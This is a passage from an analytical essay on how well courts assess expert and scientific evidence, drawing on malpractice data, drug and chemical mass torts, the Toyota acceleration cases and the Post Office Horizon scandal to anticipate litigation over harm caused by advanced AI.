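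In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected opposing witnesses and cross-examination to expose weak testimony. Lora Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, good or bad, but no better at spotting the flaws. That would tend to hurt plaintiffs in AI cases, because they bear the burden of proof and can rarely make their case without an expert. However, people in these experiments read short written materials, whereas real jurors spend days listening to witnesses, so the results probably understate what a jury can do with more time and help.

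### Malpractice claims that doctors checked

Measuring how often courts reach the right result requires an independent opinion on what the right result was. David Studdert and colleagues obtained one for medical malpractice in a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had doctors review the files of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and decide whether the patient had suffered an injury and whether a medical error had caused it. They then compared the doctors' opinions with the claims' outcomes. The table leaves out a small number of claims, mostly ones where the doctors found no injury.

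| Reviewers' opinion | Claimant received money | Claimant received nothing | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 653 | 236 | 73% |
| Injury, but no error | 145 | 370 | 28% |

The outcomes therefore matched the doctors' judgments in nearly three-quarters of these cases. The most common mistake was to deny payment to people with good claims. When insurers or courts paid for an injury without an error, they paid less, about $313,000 on average compared with about $522,000 where there had been an error. These results don't fit the view that gullible juries give large sums to people with bad claims. But the system was expensive. For every dollar that went to claimants, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other administration.

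Only about 15% of the claims ended in a verdict, so these figures mostly reflect how well lawyers and insurers settled cases. But settlements depend on what both sides expect a jury to do, so the result is indirectly encouraging about juries too. In Shavell's formula, q is the chance that an injurer has to pay. The result suggests that q is at most about 0.73, and the true value is lower because many injured patients never make a claim.

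Malpractice is also an easier subject than advanced AI. Medicine has long-established standards of care and thousands of specialists who can testify, and the patient's chart records much of what happened. A court in one of the first cases about an escaped model would have little of this, so a 73% success rate is better treated as a hopeful target for AI litigation than as a forecast.

### What help can judges get?

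A judge who doubts both sides' experts can appoint an independent one under Rule 706. In a separate opinion in *Joiner*, Justice Breyer encouraged judges to consider such appointments, pretrial hearings, and special masters (outsiders appointed to handle part of a case). Of the 118 judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on a challenge to an expert's reliability, 101 had held a hearing with witnesses, but only nine had used an independent expert and only four had used a special master.

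Court-appointed experts would be most valuable where one side has nearly all the knowledge, as in AI cases. American judges are used to leaving the evidence to the two sides, and appointing an expert means deciding whom to choose and who pays, but these are poor reasons to avoid it in AI cases. A developer can easily afford a share of the fee. The harder problem would be finding someone who understands the most advanced models and has no financial tie to a company that builds them.

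Judges can also educate themselves. Eckerd's *Judicial Gatekeeping* reports that most of the judges surveyed in Oklahoma thought it important to consider scientific standards but said they lacked sufficient access to information about them. The main source for federal judges is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency, publish together. The fourth edition came out in December 2025 with new guides to computer science and AI, including the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Judges can use such a guide to understand how a model learns or what a benchmark measures before the lawyers argue about it.

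The manual's authority depends on judges and litigants seeing it as neutral, which has become harder to sustain. The new edition also had a chapter on climate science, which the Federal Judicial Center dropped from its version in February 2026 after state attorneys general objected. AI is now the subject of political campaigns and large lawsuits, and companies or officials who dislike the AI guide have a precedent for trying to get it removed. The guide's account of the technology will also age quickly. The third edition came out in 2011, and if the fifth takes as long to appear as the fourth did, judges will be relying on a 2025 description of AI in the late 2030s.

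### When the evidence itself comes from AI

A court may also have to judge AI output that one side offers as evidence. The patient's lawyers might have a model search millions of lines of server logs for the worm's route, which could cost far less than hiring a team of engineers. If an expert relies on the result, Rule 702 applies and she has to show that the system is reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if the lawyers present the output through someone who only ran the system.

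Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks existing rules can deal with most AI evidence but agrees that they leave a gap. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

A committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the federal rules has tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some doubted that there was a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and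 others said the problem was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead for now. Its report that month (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) set out a revised draft that covers only AI. The side offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side advance notice. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the committee's notes, when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer, as is often the case, the judge should usually exclude the output unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show that it has a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise, since people can measure how often a system is wrong without understanding how it works. But it would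 put much more weight on error rates, the factor that judges in the Gatowski survey understood least.

The committee is also holding a rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under the current draft, a party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because so few judges have encountered the problem. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had dealt with such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), but this count misses any fakes that went unchallenged.

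The committee scheduled a symposium with outside experts for October 2026 to discuss whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date for any version of Rule 707 after May 2029. Until then, each trial judge will have to decide how to handle AI output offered without an expert.

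## How have courts judged the science of drugs and toxic substances?

Courts have little experience of AI, but they have judged drugs and chemicals for half a century. Scientists have since answered many of the questions those judges and juries faced, so what courts decided, and when, can be compared with what independent scientific reviews later concluded. The timing matters because a company may have withdrawn a safe drug, or sold a harmful one to millions of people, before a court rules correctly. The comparison can also be unfair to courts, which have to decide on the evidence available at the time.

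### Two questions about cause

Someone who blames a product for an illness has to prove both general causation, that the product can cause that kind of illness, and specific causation, that it caused this person's illness. Studies of large groups can answer the general question. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, warn judges that deciding what made one person ill is beyond the limits of epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Courts still have to decide, and many have relied on a simple calculation.

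Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 people develop a disease, but 300 in every 100,000 do if they have been exposed to a certain chemical. The relative risk is 300 divided by 100, or 3. About 200 of the 300 exposed patients would have stayed well without the chemical, so if nothing else sets the plaintiff apart from them, there is a two-thirds chance that it caused her disease. For any relative risk RR above 1, the probability is

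(RR − 1) / RR.

At a relative risk of 2, the probability that the exposure caused a plaintiff's disease is exactly 50%. Any higher relative risk meets the civil standard of more likely than not, so some courts require proof that the exposure more than doubled the risk. Smoking easily meets that requirement. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers, which implies a probability of about 90% that smoking caused the disease.

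The calculation goes wrong when an exposure makes a disease occur earlier. If a chemical caused cancer at 60 in people who would otherwise have developed it at 70, researchers who followed everyone until death would count the same number of cancers in the exposed and unexposed groups. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero, even though each exposed patient had lost ten healthy years because of the chemical. According to Green and colleagues, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, studies cannot distinguish an earlier case from an extra one.

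A relative risk is also an average. An overall figure of 1.5 could mean that the exposure multiplies the risk by five in a susceptible tenth of the population and by 1.1 in everyone else. The probability of causation would then be 80% for a susceptible patient and 9% for anyone else, but the formula gives 33% for everyone. Evidence about the individual can improve the estimate. If genes cause half of the cases that occur without the exposure, and a test rules them out for this plaintiff, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease.

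When courts treat a doubled risk as a strict requirement, they also distort deterrence. A product with a relative risk of 1.9 causes 47% of the cases among its users, and its maker pays for none of them. At 2.1 it causes 52%, and its maker could have to pay for all of them. The first company's chance of being held liable, q in Shavell's formula, would be zero however many people its product had made ill.

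Regulators can act on weaker evidence than courts require. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a defense lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein explaining that an agency may ban a substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, while a court must find a probability above 50%. A court can therefore be right to reject a claim about a chemical even if an agency has good reason to ban it.

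### Bendectin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Bendectin for morning sickness in 1956, and tens of millions of pregnant women took it. About 3% to 5% of babies have a birth defect, so every ten million pregnancies would produce 300,000 to 500,000 affected children even if the pill were harmless. Many of their parents would understandably suspect the drug.

Families brought more than 2,100 claims that the drug Bendectin caused birth defects. *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations* (Spiro, Witcher and colleagues, Federal Judicial Center, 1999) reports that the manufacturer apparently never tested the combination of ingredients before selling it. The lack of testing was a reasonable complaint about the company's care but not evidence that the drug did any harm. The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure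 and their own reanalysis of other people's data. The company's expert said that none of more than 30 published studies showed that the drug caused birth defects.

Merrell Dow, which by then made the drug, stopped selling it on June 9, 1983, citing bad publicity and the burden of litigation. The next year it agreed to pay $120 million to end all the claims, even though the drug almost certainly did not cause the injuries. The settlement fell through after an appeals court threw out the order that bound every claimant to it. In 1985 a jury in a pooled trial found for the company, and the verdict disposed of more than 1,200 claims.

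Other juries found for the families. Sanders (1993), a law professor, read the transcripts of six Bendectin trials to find out why verdicts departed from scientific opinion, and concluded that a trial cannot adequately convey the weight of that opinion to a lay jury. This is probably partly because each side calls a few experts, which can make a lopsided scientific record look evenly divided. Judges corrected nearly all of these verdicts. Out of about 30 trials, Spiro and colleagues count one award, of about $450,000, that survived appeal. But according to the publisher's summary of Sanders's *Bendectin on Trial*, no one collected damages in twenty years.

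The science has since become even clearer. In its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999), the FDA reviewed published studies and reports of side effects and found no safety reason for the withdrawal. It approved a new version, Diclegis, in 2013, and the Associated Press' *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013) called the original scare a false alarm. American women had gone without the drug for thirty years, although other companies kept selling it abroad.

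The courts mostly reached the right result, but the lawsuits still removed a safe drug from the market. Shavell's formula does not capture this, because it counts only the damages that a firm expects to pay. Merrell Dow paid almost none, but it could not recover its legal costs or undo the harm to its reputation.

### Silicone breast implants

Courts eventually prevented most payments over Bendectin, but most of the money for silicone breast implant claims was committed before the scientific evidence was available. In 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who blamed her implants for a connective tissue disease. In 1992 the FDA restricted implants to clinical trials because the manufacturers had not shown them to be safe. Many people took the restriction as a sign that implants were dangerous, and lawsuits multiplied. In April 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a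 settlement of about $4.25 billion.

Two months later, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published the first large comparison, of 749 women with implants and 1,498 without. Connective tissue disease was about equally common in both groups, with a relative risk of 1.06. Because such diseases are rare, the study could not rule out a much lower risk or one nearly three times as high, and the litigation continued. The settlement collapsed in 1995 because too many women had made claims, and Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy.

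In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from toxicology, immunology, epidemiology and rheumatology. They reviewed the evidence for two years and reported at the end of 1998 that it did not support a link between implants and these diseases. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, agreed in 1999. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on the general market in 2006.

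The alarm about implants was partly justified. They can rupture, harden and need surgical removal, and nobody seriously disputed those injuries. Regulators also later linked textured implants to a rare lymphoma, which the 1990s lawsuits were not about. But the panel was right about the diseases behind the largest awards, and the early juries were probably wrong.

The number of claims was a very poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Spiro and colleagues estimate that 440,000 of about 2 million women with implants (22%) made claims. The vast majority had not sued before and made claims only after receiving notice of a settlement or bankruptcy.

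### Vioxx

Vioxx was a painkiller that did cause heart attacks, and neither the regulator nor the courts stopped its sale in time. The FDA approved it in 1999. In a trial that its manufacturer, Merck, published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the FDA left Vioxx on sale, adding information about the finding to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial, in which 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo.

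Adjusted for how long the researchers followed each patient, the relative risk was 1.92. The formula gives a 48% probability that Vioxx caused a given patient's heart attack, so a court that strictly required a doubled risk could have rejected nearly every claim that rested on this trial alone. Texas came close to doing so. Its supreme court had adopted a version of the requirement in a Bendectin case, and in *Merck v. Garza* (2011) it used that rule to overturn a verdict for the family of a man who died after taking Vioxx for less than a month. The family did not have enough studies showing a doubled risk for patients who had taken a similar dose for a similar time. That may have been the right result for such short use, but the rule protected the maker of a dangerous drug as well as the maker of Bendectin, which was harmless.

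New Jersey courts were more flexible. Green and colleagues note that in *McDarby v. Merck* (2008), an expert used a clinical trial to calculate an adjusted risk for the plaintiff. An appeals court upheld the jury's award of $4.5 million in compensation to him and his wife.

Merck contested every lawsuit and won most of the trials. In November 2007, with about 27,000 suits pending, it settled for $4.85 billion, much less than investors had feared. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues had estimated in 2005 that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If so, Merck paid about $35,000 to $55,000 per case of heart disease, far below the cost of a serious heart attack to a patient and family. The settlement was only about twice Vioxx's 2003 sales of $2.5 billion.

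Courts nevertheless succeeded in uncovering facts in the Vioxx litigation. In 2008, researchers who had advised the plaintiffs used Merck's internal documents to show that company employees or hired writers had often drafted studies published under academic scientists' names. Doctors and regulators had relied on that literature.

### Zantac

The lawsuits over Zantac, a heartburn drug, show how much can depend on which court hears a case. In 2019 an independent laboratory reported that ranitidine, the drug's active ingredient, could break down into NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer. The FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw ranitidine in April 2020, after finding that NDMA built up in the pills during storage. Tens of thousands of cancer patients sued.

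A pill can contain a probable carcinogen without delivering enough of it to cause cancer. In December 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg, who oversaw the pooled federal ranitidine cases in Florida, excluded the plaintiffs' experts on general causation for all five cancers at issue and ruled for the manufacturers. She observed that no scientist outside the litigation had concluded that ranitidine causes cancer. The experts had relied heavily on studies of people exposed to NDMA, the carcinogen at issue, in other ways, such as through their diet or work, and she did not accept these studies as reliable evidence of the drug's effects.

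In May 2024, a Delaware trial judge considered similar evidence in a group of about 75,000 cases and let the experts testify. Delaware's rule on experts closely follows the federal one, so the two judges reached different results mostly because one applied it more strictly. In October 2024, while the manufacturers' appeal was pending, GSK, which developed Zantac, agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state cases without admitting liability. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's ruling in July 2025 because she had wrongly started by presuming that expert testimony should be admitted.

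The federal ruling has held up better scientifically. In a 2023 study of about 1.2 million patients in several countries, researchers found no meaningful difference in cancer rates between those who took ranitidine and those who took similar drugs. Cancers can take decades to develop, so the study doesn't exclude a small effect, but it makes a doubled risk unlikely. GSK would have had a much stronger negotiating position if it had waited nine months. Like the implant manufacturers, it paid to avoid the risk of an adverse ruling, although no harm had been established.

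### Roundup

It is harder to judge how well courts have handled the science in the dispute over Roundup, a weedkiller, because scientific bodies disagree. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American pesticides, considers it unlikely to cause cancer. They disagree partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the EPA asks whether it is likely to do so in realistic use.

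The studies point to a small risk or none. A study of about 54,000 American pesticide users, published in 2018, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue in the lawsuits. A 2019 analysis that combined several studies found a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. Even that increase implies only a 29% probability that glyphosate caused a given patient's lymphoma. A plaintiff with unusually heavy exposure might have a better case than the average suggests, but most plaintiffs would not.

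Juries also disagreed about Roundup. In 2018 the federal judge overseeing the pooled cases thought the plaintiffs' evidence was fairly weak, but he let a jury hear it. In 2019 a California jury awarded one couple about $2 billion, which the trial judge cut to $87 million. Other juries heard much the same science and found for Roundup's maker, Monsanto, which Bayer had bought in 2018.

In the small case that reached the Supreme Court, a Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him that Roundup could cause cancer, according to Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Monsanto argued that federal pesticide law bars states from requiring anything on a label beyond what federal law requires. Two federal appeals courts had rejected this argument and one had accepted it, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

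On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Court reasoned that Durnell's claim would have forced the company to add a cancer warning, a requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), the ruling bars claims that a label lacked a health warning the EPA had decided was unnecessary after assessing the data. This is narrower than a general immunity.

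The Court decided that the EPA's judgment about the label prevails over a jury's, without deciding whether Roundup causes cancer. The quality of the result therefore depends on the quality of the EPA's science. Lawyers told Savage (2026), in *Bayer won its Roundup case*, that the remaining suits would have to change their approach.

Most plaintiffs will probably accept a settlement instead. On November 20, 2026, a Missouri judge approved a deal under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, including $600 million for lawyers. Lieb (2026), in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, reports average payments of $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. Some of the patients' lawyers called this too little, while other lawyers preferred it to the growing risk of getting nothing after the Supreme Court's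 decision. The judge thought Bayer might otherwise have filed for bankruptcy.

The lawsuits also led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to households, "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns," as Savage quotes the company. If the EPA is right, the removal repeats the Bendectin mistake on a smaller scale. But the suits also exposed some misconduct. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because emails released in the litigation suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit.

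### What science panels and pooled cases changed

The implant panel clearly influenced later rulings. Its members worked for neither side and considered all of the research together. Judges could then compare each new expert's testimony with the panel's report and the growing number of studies. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several implant rulings from the following years, including one in New York in 2001 that excluded an expert because the population studies contradicted him. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that an implant plaintiff had no reliable proof of general causation.

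The panel's weakness was that it reported so late, seven years after the Hopkins verdict and more than three years after Dow Corning's bankruptcy. The company emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under a plan that still set aside more than $2 billion for implant claims. A panel that starts work when the first few cases are filed could save a great deal of money and prevent much needless fear. It might find that nobody has done the necessary studies yet, in which case it could be most useful by identifying which ones are missing.

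Pooling has had a wider effect than panels because courts use it far more often. In multidistrict litigation, a group of federal judges sends all the federal suits over a product to one trial judge, who handles everything before trial. Courts did this for 15 of the 26 major product cases that Spiro and colleagues studied. Thousands of plaintiffs can then share the cost of good experts, and the judge has time to learn the subject properly. Pooling would help people injured by an AI system in the same way, since few could afford to examine a frontier model alone.

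But when claims are pooled, a mistake affects more people. Judge Weinstein handled the pooled claims of more than 15,000 people, mostly Vietnam veterans, over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the American military had sprayed during the war. The manufacturers settled with most of them for $180 million. Weinstein then dismissed the suits of the few hundred who had refused to join, ruling that animal studies could not prove that the herbicide had caused their illnesses. In 1994 the Institute of Medicine found sufficient evidence of an association between such herbicides and several cancers, including non-Hodgkin lymphoma. An association does not prove cause, and few veterans could show how much herbicide had reached them, so some of the dismissed claims might have failed anyway. Still, a single judge had ended nearly everyone's claims while the research was at an early stage.

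Pooling can also create pressure to settle. A company that might risk losing one case may not risk losing 75,000, even if its scientific position is strong. The federal system cannot pool cases that belong in state courts, which is why GSK's victory in federal court in Florida did not protect it in state court in Delaware.

### False alarms, missed harms and sound results

| Product | What happened in court | What scientists later concluded | Assessment |
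|---|---|---|---|
| Bendectin | Company won nearly every case, after it had withdrawn the drug | No link to birth defects | False alarm, though most final rulings were sound |
| Silicone implants | Large awards and settlements before the panel reported | No link to connective tissue disease, but real local injuries | Mostly a false alarm |
| Agent Orange | $180 million settlement, remaining suits dismissed | Association with several cancers | Probably a missed harm |
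| Vioxx | $4.85 billion settlement, three years after withdrawal | Real risk to the heart | Sound result, but late and cheap for the company |
| Zantac | Experts excluded in Florida, admitted in Delaware until an appeal | No meaningful increase in cancer found so far | Sound federal ruling, costly disagreement |
| Roundup | Conflicting verdicts, then many warning claims barred | Agencies disagree | Unresolved |

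An error rate calculated from this table would be unreliable. Writers on law and science return to the Bendectin and implant cases because they went wrong in memorable ways, while routine cases in which a company pays for an injury it plainly caused get little attention. The table also omits harms that never led to a lawsuit.

The survey by Spiro and colleagues uses a better sample, though they too chose cases from the legal literature and from suggestions by judges and academics. They considered general causation clear in 14 of the 26 product cases, including asbestos, thalidomide and a defective heart valve. It was mixed in three, disputed in six and unclear in three, even after years of litigation. The three unclear cases were Bendectin, Agent Orange and computer keyboards, which thousands of office workers blamed for pain in their hands and arms. None of the three produced a steady flow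 of successful claims. About twenty keyboard cases reached a verdict, and the manufacturers won the vast majority.

This suggests that courts usually filter out claims with weak evidence of cause, and that baseless mass torts are less common than the famous examples imply. But the evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used past court judgments, as well as the consensus of observers, to decide which causes were clear. Some of their labels are also out of date. In 1999 they listed as disputed the claims that the diet drug combination fen-phen damaged heart valves and that tampons caused toxic shock syndrome. Scientists now accept that both products can cause these harms.

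## How have courts judged faults in machines and software?

In disputes over drugs, the hard question is often whether the product can cause the illness at all. A machine such as a car can clearly injure someone, so the two sides usually argue about whether the machine failed or the user made a mistake. If the machine runs on software, the best evidence is often in code and logs that only its maker has.

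### How a plaintiff proves a design defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if one item differs from the maker's plans, as when a car leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc. It has a design defect if the plans themselves are unreasonably dangerous. Every copy of a program is the same, so lawsuits over software mostly allege design defects.

Many states use a risk-utility test, under which the plaintiff usually has to show that a safer alternative design was available at a reasonable cost. The jury then weighs the cost of that design against its benefit, roughly as in the Hand formula. Suppose a carmaker could have added software that cuts engine power whenever the driver presses the brake. Adding it to a million cars at $10 each would cost $10 million. If it would save five lives and the jury values each at $10 million, the benefit is $50 million, so the cars without it are defective.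 The plaintiff will normally need an expert to describe the alternative and estimate the harm it would have prevented.

Under the older and simpler consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The test works well for a car that speeds up on its own, but buyers have no clear expectations about how a complex system should behave in an unusual emergency. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court therefore limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Oklahoma and Florida, where juries later ruled against Toyota and Tesla, both allow the test.

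Sometimes a plaintiff can win without identifying a specific defect. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and the evidence rules out other likely explanations. For example, if the brakes of a new car fail on the drive home from the dealer, the buyer doesn't have to find the faulty part. Some lawyers hope to extend the doctrine to AI models, but it helps plaintiffs much less when the user may have caused the accident.

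### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In the early 2000s, Toyota replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors and a computer. Some drivers complained that their cars sped up on their own. In 2009 and 2010, the company recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Hundreds of people sued over deaths and injuries, and many argued that mats and pedals could not explain every incident and that the electronics were at fault, according to Claims Journal (2013).

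The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, had little software expertise, so it asked NASA for help. Over ten months, NASA engineers tested circuits, exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation and analyzed more than 280,000 lines of code. They could imagine a software failure that would open the throttle without alerting the backup system, but found nothing in the code that would produce one. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause for the dangerous incidents, but that this did not prove one was impossible. NHTSA had also read the crash recorders of 58 cars whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. More than half of the recorders showed no braking, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

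The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the source code through discovery. Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in software built into machines, says in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that he examined the code with a team and wrote a report of more than 800 pages. He may have had better information than NASA. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, alleges that Toyota withheld important code from NASA and misrepresented how well the Camry protected its memory from corruption.

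Barr concentrated on one part of the program, which controlled the throttle and ran some of the fail-safes. A single altered bit in the computer's memory could stop this part, leaving the throttle open and disabling some of the protection against that. When the plaintiffs' experts deliberately stopped it in a test car with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds. If the failure began while the driver was already braking, the car would not recover until she took her foot completely off the brake, which few frightened drivers would try.

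An Oklahoma jury was the first to hear such evidence. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry, a model year outside the recalls, when she found she couldn't stop. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tires left skid marks of 100 and 50 feet before the car hit an embankment, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The crash seriously injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

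In October 2013 the *Bookout* jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set them (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). The company had previously won jury trials in New York and Philadelphia, and another in Los Angeles earlier that month. None of those juries had heard extensive testimony about the source code, which was new in *Bookout* according to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013). That testimony is therefore the most likely reason for the different result, although the crashes also differed.

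In the terms used in drug cases, Barr had strong evidence of general causation and much weaker evidence of specific causation. He showed that the software could make a Camry accelerate, but a corrupted bit disappears when the driver turns off the engine, so nobody could check whether this had happened in Bookout's car. The skid marks show that she was trying to stop, but a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may also reach for the parking brake. Raftery (2013), an engineer who read the transcript, complained in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* that the people in court had discussed the marks badly, though the marks should have supported clear conclusions about speed and braking.

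That same month, a federal judge in California let a similar claim go to a jury even though the plaintiff could not say which software fault had caused her crash. His reasoning was close to the malfunction doctrine. Toyota soon began settling hundreds of cases, so juries did not test Barr's theory repeatedly. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation, but that investigation concerned misleading the public about floor mats and pedals.

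Pedal mistakes probably explain most of the complaints, and the Oklahoma jury may have been wrong about Bookout's crash. But the lawsuits exposed serious weaknesses in the software that the federal investigation had not revealed.

### The Post Office and its computer

British courts made a much worse mistake over software, mostly in criminal cases. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to replace any money that went missing. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

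Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and courts went back to presuming that computers work. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption. If she shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it was working.

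*Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic wording of the presumption that a machine was working properly, which refers to "mechanical instruments". The presumption makes sense for a speedometer, which usually either works or fails in a way that somebody will notice. But a large accounting system can work in thousands of branches and still corrupt the records of a few. In the Post Office Horizon cases, a subpostmaster could see that her figures were wrong, but Fujitsu kept the error logs that contained the evidence of why.

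Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, challenged the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, at her trial in 2010 and had an expert witness. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that caused discrepancies in the accounts of dozens of branches, and had noted that it might affect legal cases. Nobody told the jury about this discussion, and it convicted her. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

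Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a journalism blog, reproduces a statement by a member of the House of Lords who wanted to overturn the presumption and said it had contributed to the Horizon convictions. The presumption may not have been the main cause. Prosecutors also had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defense, and Misra might well have been acquitted if they had fulfilled it. But if prosecutors had been required to prove that Horizon worked, they would have had to examine the error logs themselves.

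The facts came out in a civil suit by about 550 subpostmasters. In December 2019, after experts for both sides had studied Fujitsu's internal error records, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was far from robust. He also found that Fujitsu employees could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. By October 2025, officials had identified 611 people covered by that law, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords that by the end of January 2026 the government had paid more than £1.4 billion to over 11,300 Horizon victims,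 most of whom had never been convicted (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the government asked for views and suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. This is a sensible boundary, because section 69 would now cover almost every document in a criminal trial. The government has also worried that changing the burden of proof could delay prosecutions. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, quotes this objection and disputes it, arguing that the more widely courts rely on computer evidence, the more they need to examine it.

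In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In March she proposed a milder version that would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if no reasonable challenge was possible, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, and the bill they would have changed has since become law. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had understood from a meeting with the minister that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). He pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function.

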